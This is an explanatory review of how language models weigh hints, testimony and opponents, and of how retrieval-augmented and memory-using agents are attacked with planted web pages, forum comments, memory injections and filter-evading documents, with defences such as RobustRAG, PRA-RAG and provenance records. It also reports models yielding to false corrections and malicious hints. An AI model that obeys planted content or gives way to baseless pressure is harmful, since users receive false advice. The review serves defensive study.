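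The three models, Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B, resembled Bayesian agents in one respect. The average shift was about the same whether the hinted option had started at 10% or at 90%, and the hint hardly changed the ratios between the other three options. A Bayesian agent would show both effects when updating on a report with a fixed likelihood ratio.

The size of the shift is harder to defend. The dog's opinion added 2.40 to Qwen's log-odds on average, multiplying the odds by 11, which would raise an option from 25% to 79%. The professor's opinion added 3.86, enough to raise it from 25% to 94%. Gemma's shifts were 2.08 for the dog and 3.42 for the professor. In one run, SmolLM3 reasoned that the dog was an expert, although the user probably was not.

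### Sources with a stated accuracy

A model might reasonably suspect that anyone who mentions an answer in a test question knows something, dog or no dog. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a second test on Qwen and Gemma, in which the prompt stated how accurate the source was. An independent predictor was right with probability r and otherwise picked one of the three wrong options at random. If X is correct, this predictor names X with probability r. If another option is correct, it names X with probability (1 − r)/3. Its prediction should therefore change the log-odds of X by

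log(3r / (1 − r)).

At 25% accuracy, which is what random guessing achieves, this is log 1 = 0. At 5% it is log(0.15/0.95) = −1.85, and at 95% it is log(2.85/0.05) = 4.04.

| Stated accuracy | Shift under Bayes' rule | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 2.00 | 1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 2.53 | 1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | 2.70 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.89 | 1.61 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.68 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 3.99 | 1.91 |

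Raising a predictor's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should increase the shift in log-odds by 5.89, but it increased Qwen's by only 1.46 and Gemma's by 0.40. Qwen was close to the benchmark at 95%, but it treated a predictor with 5% accuracy as if it were right 81% of the time. Gemma treated every predictor between 5% and 95% as if it were right 60% to 69% of the time, so it trusted bad predictors too much and good ones too little. A prediction from a predictor that is never right should rule out the option it names, but it raised the share of runs in which Qwen chose that option from 49% to 79%.

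Both models can move away from an option when told to, with a shift of −3.1 in Qwen and −1.5 in Gemma when a professor thought the answer was "not (X)". But they apparently failed to work out that an endorsement of (X) from a source that is always wrong also means "not (X)". The answers alone can't show where the reasoning failed. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) notes that a model may miss a cue about the source, notice it without using it, or use it but respond more strongly to something else, such as repetition.

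### A source that wants to mislead

Guo and colleagues also attributed the hint to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". A model that expects deception should shift away from the hinted option or not shift at all, since the most an opponent can do is make his hints uninformative. The average shift was +0.44 in both models, enough to raise an option's probability from 25% to 34%. This is much less than for the dog, so the description of the source had an effect. On some questions the models shifted away from the hint. In the reasoning that Guo and colleagues examined, the models sometimes rejected the suggestion because of its source and sometimes treated it as an instruction.

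An average also understates what an opponent could achieve, because an opponent can choose which questions to ask. On 425 questions for which the suggested option was wrong, the malicious hint raised Qwen's probability of choosing it by about 6 percentage points. Guo and colleagues then selected the 20% of questions on which Qwen had most readily followed a friend's hint, and on those the malicious hint raised the probability by 19 points. An opponent could use harmless hints to find the questions on which a malicious hint will work.

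People seem to account for a source's motives more systematically than language models do. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research in which a Bayesian model that infers the adviser's intentions best described how people used advice. It also cites a finding that people consider research less credible once they learn it was privately funded.

### Does training reward following hints?

Developers often train a model by rewarding some answers while penalising it for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Suppose the reward for giving the hinted answer is R and the penalty has weight β. With a standard penalty (relative entropy), the best response is to add

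R/β

to the log-odds that the earlier model gave the hinted answer. The addition is the same whoever gave the hint. If users tend to be right, or raters like agreement, such training could teach a model to follow hints in general.

Guo and colleagues tested this on a small network with 800 artificial questions. The network first learned to weight two sources correctly, one that was right about 47.5% of the time and one that only guessed. They then rewarded it equally for following either source (R/β = 1.67). After 5,000 updates, the network shifted substantially towards the guessing source's suggestions and even more towards the better source's.

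This shows that such training can produce the effect. Guo and colleagues did not have the real models' training records, and they do not claim that it explains those models' behaviour. They also chose to analyse the network after 5,000 updates because its responses then resembled those of the language models. The mechanism explains only part of the pattern. Adding a constant to the correct Bayesian shifts would raise them all equally and leave the gap between 5% and 95% accuracy at 5.89. Gemma's gap was 0.40, so the model must also have made little use of the stated accuracy.

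### Larger and newer models

All three models in the hint experiments have only 2 to 4 billion parameters, because sampling hundreds of reasoned answers per question from much larger models would have been too expensive.

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025), an earlier study of larger models, gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o different kinds of evidence and asked how confident they were in their answers. Evidence for the correct answer raised confidence, as it should. Evidence about a different question should change nothing, but it lowered GPT-4o's confidence on science questions from 92.5% to 86.1%. When GPT-3.5-turbo was given false working for arithmetic problems, its accuracy fell from 8% to 2% while its confidence rose from 74% to 93%. That rise doesn't by itself violate Bayes' rule, because the study recorded confidence in whichever answer the model gave. A model that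 mistakenly trusted the false working would be right to become more confident in a new, wrong answer.

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro. A simulated user disagreed with answers that the model had given consistently. Some of these answers were correct and some were wrong, so giving way could be a mistake or an improvement. The user only insisted, claimed expertise or named a textbook, without giving any argument.

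To separate judgement from mere willingness to give way, Basta and colleagues used a measure from signal detection theory,

d′ = z(share of right users to whom the model gives way) − z(share of wrong users to whom it gives way),

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that gives way to 90% of right users and 50% of wrong ones has a d′ of 1.28. So does a model that gives way to 50% and 10%. The second is more stubborn, but no better at telling a correction from a manipulation.

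The two GPT-6 models had a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8 and gave way to wrong users in at most 25% of conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models had a d′ below 0.9. A larger model isn't necessarily better at resisting wrong users. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, gave way in 96% to 100% of conversations whether the user was right or wrong, more often than a Ministral model with 3 billion.

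When the user named a textbook, five of the seven models were more likely to give way, and DeepSeek and the Ministral models became worse at telling right users from wrong ones. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that could tell real textbooks from invented ones should have done better. More forceful wording had little effect on most models, but it made the GPT-6 models give way less often.

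The same models were much harder to push into a forbidden action. As customer-support agents, they were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system reported that it had verified the user. Five of the seven never made the change without valid verification, in 960 attempts each. Llama was one of the five, although it had abandoned nearly every correct answer. The user could not write the verification signal, and the agent's instructions told it to trust that signal over anything else. Basta and colleagues tested only this one kind of request.

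### Rejecting true corrections

The simplest remedy for gullibility is to make a model less likely to change its answers, but this can also make it reject true corrections. Basta and colleagues told three models to change an answer only if they rechecked it and found it wrong, or if the user gave a sound argument. When users claimed expertise, Llama gave way to incorrect users 11% of the time, down from 97%, but it also accepted only 38% of true corrections, down from 99%. GPT-6 Luna gave way less often to both correct and incorrect users, and got no better at telling them apart.

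Training can have the same result. In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples of resisting bare pressure and examples of accepting testimony. They varied the weight on accepting testimony, then tested the model with a reliable source and with one described as no better than a coin toss.

| Weight on accepting testimony | Resists bare pressure | Follows the reliable source | Rejects the coin-toss source |
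|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | 67% | 52% |
| 0 | 68% | 0% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 54% | 30% |
| 2 | 31% | 97% | 0% |

No weight produced a model that followed the reliable source and rejected the unreliable one. The training labels depended on whether a message contained testimony, not on whether its source was reliable, so training did not reward the model for distinguishing the two sources. The model also lost some of its initial ability to do so.

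Yang and Yeung then trained the model on examples in which the correct response did depend on reliability. Suppose the model gives its own answer a probability of p, and a source that is right with probability r asserts the only alternative. The odds of the model's answer become

p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r,

which is below 1 exactly when r is greater than p. The model should therefore switch if the source is more reliable than its own judgement. After training, it made the right decision in 84% of cases, compared with 64% before. It also became better at holding out against a "senior expert" with a stated accuracy of 50%. It still demanded somewhat more reliability than the rule requires, so it rejected some corrections it should have accepted.

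This training helps against noisy sources that report their own accuracy honestly. But when a source's claim about its accuracy conflicted with a separate record of its past performance, the model relied on the claim, which an adversary can falsify.

The rule also implies that the source alone doesn't determine whether a model should follow it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found this in all nine models they tested. When a source's wrong answers were near misses, a source of almost any fixed reliability up to 95% helped a model on questions it was bad at and harmed it on questions it was good at. Fixed policies such as "trust professors" or "ignore strangers" therefore work poorly.

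### Updating over a long game

Suppose an opponent in a game is one of two types. The first type plays action A 80% of the time, and the second plays it 40% of the time. If the opponent picks each move independently, every A should add log 2 to the log-odds of the first type, whether it comes in round 1 or round 15.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared models' belief updates with Bayesian updates. Llama 3.1 70B's updates were about the right size in the early rounds of a repeated two-player game but too small later. By round 10, the correlation between the models' updates and the Bayesian ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. In a form of poker and in The Chameleon, a word game with a bluffing player, the correlation had fallen that far by the third turn.

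The opponent in the repeated game followed a fixed random strategy, so the models had no good reason to discount its later moves. Some methods from online learning also make smaller updates over time, but they reduce the weight of all past evidence equally. A model whose updates shrink gives the most weight to what it saw first, which would help an opponent who starts honestly and cheats later. Sobotka and colleagues also found that the first and latest moves were easier to recover from a model's internal state than those in the middle. They suggest an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and end and defecting in between.

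A model with better beliefs won't necessarily play better. Sobotka and colleagues decoded a model's belief in the repeated game and found that choosing the best reply to it would have earned more than the model's own choices in about 95% of games.

In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents playing Werewolf an external record of who was probably lying. In Werewolf, a few players secretly work against the rest and lie about it. Over 200 matched pairs of games, the honest side won 39% with the record and 20.5% without it. But the agents' actions matched what the record implied only about 21% of the time, and the record helped the honest side more when only the werewolves had it than when only the honest side did. Gao and colleagues therefore leave open why the record was associated with more wins.

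### What do these tests count as a belief?

The experiments measure different things. Guo and colleagues measured the share of sampled answers, which may differ from the probability a model would state. A model that always picked the more likely of two options would choose it in every run, even if it gave that option a probability of only 51%. This difference could distort the size of a shift, but it can't explain a shift towards an option that the source's stated record rules out.

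Sobotka and colleagues trained simple linear models to predict hidden facts about the game, such as an opponent's card, from a language model's internal activity. They call these predictions internal beliefs, though not necessarily beliefs in the philosophical sense. In four of five tests, the predictions were more accurate than the model's answers to direct questions, so a stated probability can understate how much information a model has.

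Two agents can also give the same probability but respond differently to new evidence. An agent that starts out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and then sees k heads in n tosses, should give the next head a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). That is 50% both for an agent that has seen one head in two tosses and for one that has seen twenty in forty. If each then sees only four heads in sixteen more tosses, the first should fall to 30% and the second to 43%.

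In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a belief's resistance to change its weight, and measure it as the number of new observations the belief is worth. They showed nine models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either 64 coin tosses or a summary of the counts. Both contain the same evidence about the coin, so both should be worth 64 observations. Depending on the model and the question, the tosses were worth 20 to 53 and the summary 9 to 151. Larger models came no closer to 64. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote down the counts, both forms were worth 58 to 67. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 were near 64 with both forms, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% as much weight as the tosses.

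Li and colleagues also gave six of the models a probability from a source with a stated track record. A Bayesian agent would discount the claim at once and drop it if the tosses contradicted it. Only Qwen3-32B did both. The wording of the question also mattered. Llama-3.1-8B kept to the source's figure despite sixteen new observations when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, but revised it when asked about the next toss.

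### Awareness of an opponent or a rule of thumb?

A model can also give the right answer against an opponent without taking the opponent into account. *Robust Is Salient* (Huynh, 2026) describes a game in which a speaker has to convey a hidden pair of concepts by choosing one clue from a short menu. An opponent who knows the pair then argues for whichever wrong pair the clue leaves most plausible. Huynh calculated the best clue against a strong opponent for each of 108 test items, and in every case it was also the clue that best described the true pair.

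Telling seven small models about the opponent changed their choices on 30 to 77 of the items, but the test could not show whether they were anticipating him or just picking the most descriptive clue. Huynh recommends checking whether the two strategies give the same answer before running any model, which only requires calculating both answers.

The models in that test were sending messages, but tests of models that receive messages can have the same flaw. If every source lies and the right response is not to update, a model that ignores all advice will pass. A test can catch such a model by including true corrections, as Basta and colleagues did, or a predictor that is described as never right. When that predictor gives a hint, a model that follows hints will move towards the option it names, a model that ignores hints will not move, and only a model that uses the stated accuracy will move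 away from that option.

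## What protects an agent whose search results or memory contain planted claims?

A language model's training doesn't cover later events or a company's private files. Many agents therefore use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search program finds the passages in a large collection of documents that best match the user's question and puts them in the model's prompt. The model answers from those passages. Several AI search products, including Google's search summaries, work this way.

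An opponent can influence the agent without touching the model, because anyone who can publish a web page, edit a wiki or comment on a forum may get a sentence into the prompt. The search program selects passages that match the question, whether or not they are true. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) mentions that unreliable web content led a Google summary to suggest putting glue on pizza.

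### Irrelevant, mistaken and planted pages

A search may return irrelevant pages, pages with honest mistakes, and pages written to mislead the agent. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, compared wrong pages by human authors with planted ones. They asked six models 49 yes-or-no questions about medical treatments, first with no document and then with a single page. The table shows how often two of the models answered neutrally worded questions in line with the medical evidence.

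| What the model received | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 89% | 82% | 86% | 86% |
| Accurate page | 98% | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong page by a human author | 38% | 43% | 70% | 80% |
| Machine rewrite of a wrong page | 61% | 56% | 86% | 91% |
| Planted page, written from scratch for the question | 4% | 3% | 19% | 31% |

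The machine rewrites did less harm than the human pages, so planting a page doesn't in itself make it more misleading. But an opponent can try several methods and keep the most effective one, which here was writing a new page that argued for the wrong answer. Assessors labelled the human pages by accuracy and credibility, not by their authors' motives, so those pages probably include some deliberate falsehoods as well as honest mistakes. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that the models did better on COVID-19 because their developers had trained them harder against misinformation about it.

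Adding an accurate page only partly made up for a planted one. When the user's wording favoured the right answer, GPT-4.1 answered 2% of general health questions correctly with only the worst kind of planted page, and 39% or 45% with an accurate page as well, depending on the order of the pages. The ratio of accurate to planted passages mattered more. GPT-4.1 often answered every question correctly when it had eight accurate passages and two planted ones. With eight of the worst planted passages and two accurate ones, it was right on only 4% of general health questions, even when the user's wording favoured the right answer.

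*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) also tested irrelevant passages. Fasolino gave a small Llama model three passages for each of 37 questions about well-known facts and told it to answer only from those passages. A program then altered some passages by replacing a name, changing a number or inserting a "not". In the table, "correct answers lost" is the share of answers that were right with clean passages but not with altered ones.

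| Altered passages | Correct answers lost | Answers that repeated an altered claim | Answers that declined to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31% |
| 1 | 36% | 11% | 35% |
| 2 | 54% | 24% | 46% |
| 3 | 72% | 15% | 63% |

With three true but irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer every time. It therefore gave fewer correct answers than it did with tampered passages, but no false ones. With no passages and permission to use its own knowledge, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 78% with clean passages. The instruction to rely on the passages kept it from answering when they were irrelevant and made it easy to mislead when they were false.

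More than half of the answers that repeated an altered claim also said there wasn't enough information, so declining to answer didn't necessarily mean the model had rejected the false claim. The percentages are rough because there were so few questions, and the true figure for three altered passages could be anywhere from about 52% to 92%. The program altered passages by fixed rules without checking what would mislead the model, so its changes were closer to noise than to an opponent's choices.

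### Answering from each passage separately

When a model reads all its passages in one prompt, a single planted passage can change how it treats the rest, for example by including an instruction to ignore them. Xiang and colleagues prevent this with a method called RobustRAG.

1. The agent splits the retrieved passages into groups, which may contain just one passage each.
2. The model answers the question from each group separately, or says "I don't know".
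3. A program combines the answers by a rule that limits the influence of each group.

A planted passage can then change only its own group's answer. For multiple-choice questions, the rule in the last step is a simple vote.

Suppose the agent retrieves ten passages about the world's highest mountain and puts each in its own group. The opponent has planted two of them, pushing the two lowest-ranked honest passages out of the results. The table shows some ways the votes from the other eight could split, and the worst result the opponent can cause with the two planted votes.

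| Honest votes for Everest | Honest votes for K2 | Honest "don't know" | Worst final result | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | Everest wins 6–3 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | Everest wins 4–3 | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4–4 tie | No |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | K2 wins 4–3 | No |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 2–2 tie | No |

The result is certified if the leading answer's margin among the honest votes is larger than the number of planted passages, which is two here. That answer then wins whatever the planted passages contain, even if the opponent knows the method, the model and the question. In the last row, two planted passages prevent certification even though 80% of the passages are honest, because most of the honest ones don't answer the question.

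Researchers compute certificates on test questions, where they know the right answer and which passages are honest. An agent in use sees only the ten votes. If it knows that at most two are planted, it can conclude that an answer leading by three or more also led among the honest passages, because removing two planted votes from that answer would still leave it ahead. The answer could still be wrong, since honest passages can be mistaken.

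Answers in free text need a different rule, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" give the same answer in different strings. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each word once per answer, and keeps the words that appear often enough. The model then answers the question again, seeing these words but none of the passages. With ten usable answers, Xiang and colleagues' settings keep a word that appears in at least two. One planted passage can't make RobustRAG keep "Fuji" by itself, but it can repeat a word from one honest answer so that the word is kept. To certify a question, a program tries every set of words that the opponent could cause RobustRAG to keep and records the worst resulting answer.

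The next table shows results for Llama 2 with one planted passage among ten. Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which the answer is guaranteed to be right, whatever that passage contains.

| Questions | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
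| Natural Questions, short answers | 57% | 56% | 31% |

Ordinary RAG has no certified accuracy. RobustRAG's certified accuracy falls as an attacker controls more of the ten passages, and it reaches zero at five.

Reading passages separately reduces accuracy only slightly on these questions, but it reduces quality more when the model writes longer texts. When the model wrote short biographies, the keyword version lowered its quality score from 72 to 62 out of 100. A second version, which adds up the model's probabilities for each next word across the groups, scored 71, but its guaranteed score was lower. Larger groups let the model combine more information, but ten passages in groups of three make only four groups, and two planted passages can corrupt half of them. Questions whose answers depend on several passages are especially difficult, and Xiang and colleagues leave them for future work.

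The method is also slower than ordinary RAG, taking 2.8 to 3.7 times as long on short-answer questions in the keyword version and 1.2 to 2.9 times as long in the probability version. The slowdown is much less than tenfold because each of the ten prompts contains only one passage.

### Choosing passages before the model answers

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) compares the passages with one another first, so the model has to answer only once. The method represents each passage by an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It forms many small combinations of passages and looks for one that is close to more than half of the others, much as a median stays close to the bulk of the data. The model then receives a weighted average of the embeddings in that combination.

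Tan and colleagues report 71% accuracy on a standard set of search questions when 20% of the retrieved passages were planted, with the attacker's chosen answer given only 1% of the time.

The method requires more than half of the combinations to be free of planted text, which is stricter than requiring most passages to be clean. Ten passages make 45 pairs, of which 28 are clean if two passages are planted, but only 21 if three are. With combinations of four passages, even two planted ones are too many. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Twenty passages make 15,504 combinations of five, so the program has to use a random sample.

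PRA-RAG's guarantee is also weaker than a certified answer. Tan and colleagues prove a limit on how far planted passages can move the chosen embedding, but a small move could still change the answer, because two passages that differ only in the name of a mountain may have very similar embeddings. Their argument that the chosen combination stays among the honest passages assumes that planted text lies some distance from the honest ones, so an opponent who knows this has a reason to imitate honest text closely.

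### When planted pages fill the results

Both methods work only if the opponent controls a minority of the retrieved passages. Xiang and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for web search, because an opponent can hardly take over all of the top-ranked sites. But the opponent's share of the results can be far larger than his share of the collection, because the search program ranks passages by how well they match the question, and he can write pages to match a particular question.

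In one of Amirshahi and colleagues' tests, a ranking program searched a mixture of accurate, wrong and planted pages and chose ten passages for each general health question. Planted pages made up 77% of the mixture but supplied about 94% of the chosen passages. Given these passages, GPT-4.1 answered only 13% of neutrally worded questions correctly.

*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) started with a much smaller share, planting ten documents for each targeted question and less than 0.04% of each collection in total. Planted documents still made up at least half of the retrieved passages, and RobustRAG stopped working. The theorem behind RobustRAG's certificates still holds, because it doesn't cover cases where planted passages are so common.

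An opponent may not need his own web pages to plant claims. *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* (Antipov, 2026) describes a paper by Hal Triedman, Tingwei Zhang and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell University on short insertions in forum comments. They found that AI research agents drew on sites with user-written content, such as Reddit, Wikipedia and Quora, for about half of all queries, and that nearly a quarter of the agents' citations led to such sites. In one test, a short advertisement in a discussion of food near Austin made a model recommend the advertised restaurant. In another, the answer included an invented dating app.

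The Cornell group changed the text on its way to the agent instead of posting anything on Reddit. Their examples therefore show what can happen once an agent reads such a comment, but not how often a real one would survive the moderators and reach an agent. To examine one of the steps in between, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, sent 10,000 questions to Reddit's own AI search, three times each. They found that it strongly favours comments that are already prominent and reply directly to the original post. An opponent who could make his comment prominent, for example with votes from accounts he controls, would therefore have a better chance of getting it into the answer.

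Counting passages can also overstate how many independent sources an agent has. If six news sites copy the same planted press release, RobustRAG gives it six votes. The agent could give all passages with a common origin a single vote, but it would first have to know where each claim came from.

### Claims that return from memory

Many assistants save notes about their users and past tasks. If an assistant saves a planted claim, the claim can influence answers long after its source page has disappeared from the search results. A vote among newly retrieved passages doesn't help if the assistant treats the saved note as something it already knows.

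In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reported a warning from the security company Forcepoint. In Forcepoint's scenario, an assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text on the page describes a company as the official provider of emergency bookings, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later, an airline cancels the user's flight, and the assistant recommends the company.

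Microsoft (2026) had already found real attempts of this kind in February. Some companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages that, when clicked, opened the visitor's own assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of links from email traffic, Microsoft found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all legitimate businesses, in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance.

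Microsoft's February findings show that companies try to plant memories, but not how often they succeed, because Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many assistants saved the claims or changed their advice. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a site may also trust comments that strangers leave there.

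Attacks that plant false records in an agent's memory have had high success rates in laboratory tests. TechRadar describes one such attack from 2025, called MINJA, which used ordinary queries and needed no special access. It planted the records in more than 95% of attempts, and over 70% of its attacks then had the intended effect. But according to a January 2026 paper on agents that handle health records, these tests took place under idealised conditions, and little is known about how such attacks work in realistic use.

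### Keeping a record of where beliefs came from

A saved claim without a source can mislead an agent that otherwise reasons correctly. Suppose an agent starts at even odds on a hypothesis H and reads a page that favours H by 4 to 1, so its belief rises to 80%. It saves a note that supports H but doesn't record the source. Later it reads the note and then the same page again. If it counts these as two more independent reports, the odds become 64 to 1 and its belief rises to 98.5%. With a record of sources, the agent would see that all three reports came from one page and stay at 80%. If it then learned that the page was planted, it could remove the page's contribution and return to 50%.

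Forcepoint proposes that an assistant store each memory with its source, the type of source, whether the user confirmed it, and a risk score. Instructions about future behaviour and the sudden appearance of an unfamiliar company would both raise the score. If a new claim contradicted an old one, the assistant would hold the new claim until the user chose between them. This stops new claims from silently overwriting existing memories, but it requires the user's attention and wouldn't catch a planted claim that doesn't contradict an existing memory.

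An October 2026 proposal applies the idea to all of an agent's stored beliefs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, would record five things about each belief:

- how strongly the agent holds it;
- how uncertain it is;
- the evidence for it;
- the reliability of the source;
- how easily someone could manipulate it, for example by framing.

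Before a belief changes, a separate check compares the size of the change with the evidence for it, and blocks the change if it is large, has little evidence and seems to exploit a weakness. The system gives other agents' agreement with a claim less weight if they seem to share a source or to be coordinating. An auditor can later see what changed a belief and when.

Li and colleagues report early results from a prototype. On 1,013 tests of deception with text and images, the system cut the share of unsafe outcomes from 68% to 8% and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. Unprotected agents chose the attacker's tool in 26 of 400 attacks (6.5%) on their tools and memory, and protected agents never did. These figures compare the whole system with no defence, so they don't isolate the records' contribution. The attacks came from existing benchmarks that weren't designed to defeat this system.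 The system also reduced manipulation in the team's simulations, but these rely on assumptions about how beliefs respond to signals, so they illustrate the idea more than they test it.

Even a perfect record shows only where a claim came from. The agent still has to decide how reliable the source is, and an opponent can earn a high rating by telling the truth for months. The record is most useful after someone discovers the deception, because the agent can then find every belief that depended on it.

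Few researchers have worked on protecting agents from planted claims. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 135 studies from May 2020 to April 2026. Of these, 42 were mainly about attacks that plant content before the search, and only four mainly proposed defences at that stage, such as checking the integrity of documents and tracking their sources.

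### Testing against an opponent who knows the defence

Most defences have no certificate, so researchers judge them by attacking them. Xiang and colleagues warn that the results are too optimistic if a stronger attack exists, and that such attacks have refuted many published claims of security. In their own tests on short-answer questions from RealtimeQA, a Mistral model with RobustRAG was right 71% of the time without an attack and 72% of the time under each of two known attacks. Its certified accuracy was only 38%, so the certificate doesn't rule out a stronger attack that would make the model fail on up to 62% of the questions.

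An attacker who knows which features a filter detects can avoid them when writing planted text. Jung and colleagues found that several earlier attacks were easy to detect because the planted documents repeated the user's question to rank highly in the search. A simple filter for this repetition kept the success rate of those attacks below 12%. Jung and colleagues then wrote planted documents that didn't repeat the question and that mixed false claims with accurate text. They tested these against seven defences, including the repetition filter and RobustRAG. Averaged over the defences, GPT-5.4-mini gave the answer the attacker wanted 62% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 55% of the time.

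The strongest defence in this test, TrustRAG, removes documents that are suspiciously similar to one another or contradict the model's existing knowledge. It also removes much legitimate evidence. On questions about invented events, which a model can answer only by using documents, TrustRAG discarded 91% of the search results. Accuracy fell from 29% to 6% even without an attack. An agent that needs new information would lose most of the benefit of searching.

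Xu and colleagues find a similar weakness across the field. Many defences assume that planted text looks unusual or is easy to separate from honest text, but newer attacks use fluent text that fits the rest of the collection. Researchers also tend to test defences on questions that the attacker knows in advance. Nearly half of the attack studies (31 of 64) cover a wider range of unknown questions or records, but only 2 of the 56 defence studies do.

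These findings give little reason to trust a filter tested only against older attacks, but they don't prove that every filter fails. Jung and colleagues used one general attack against all seven defences, so attacks tailored to each might do better still. Their models were smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, which may be better at recognising planted claims. A fair test of a leading model would let the attacker study its defences first and revise the planted documents after each failure.
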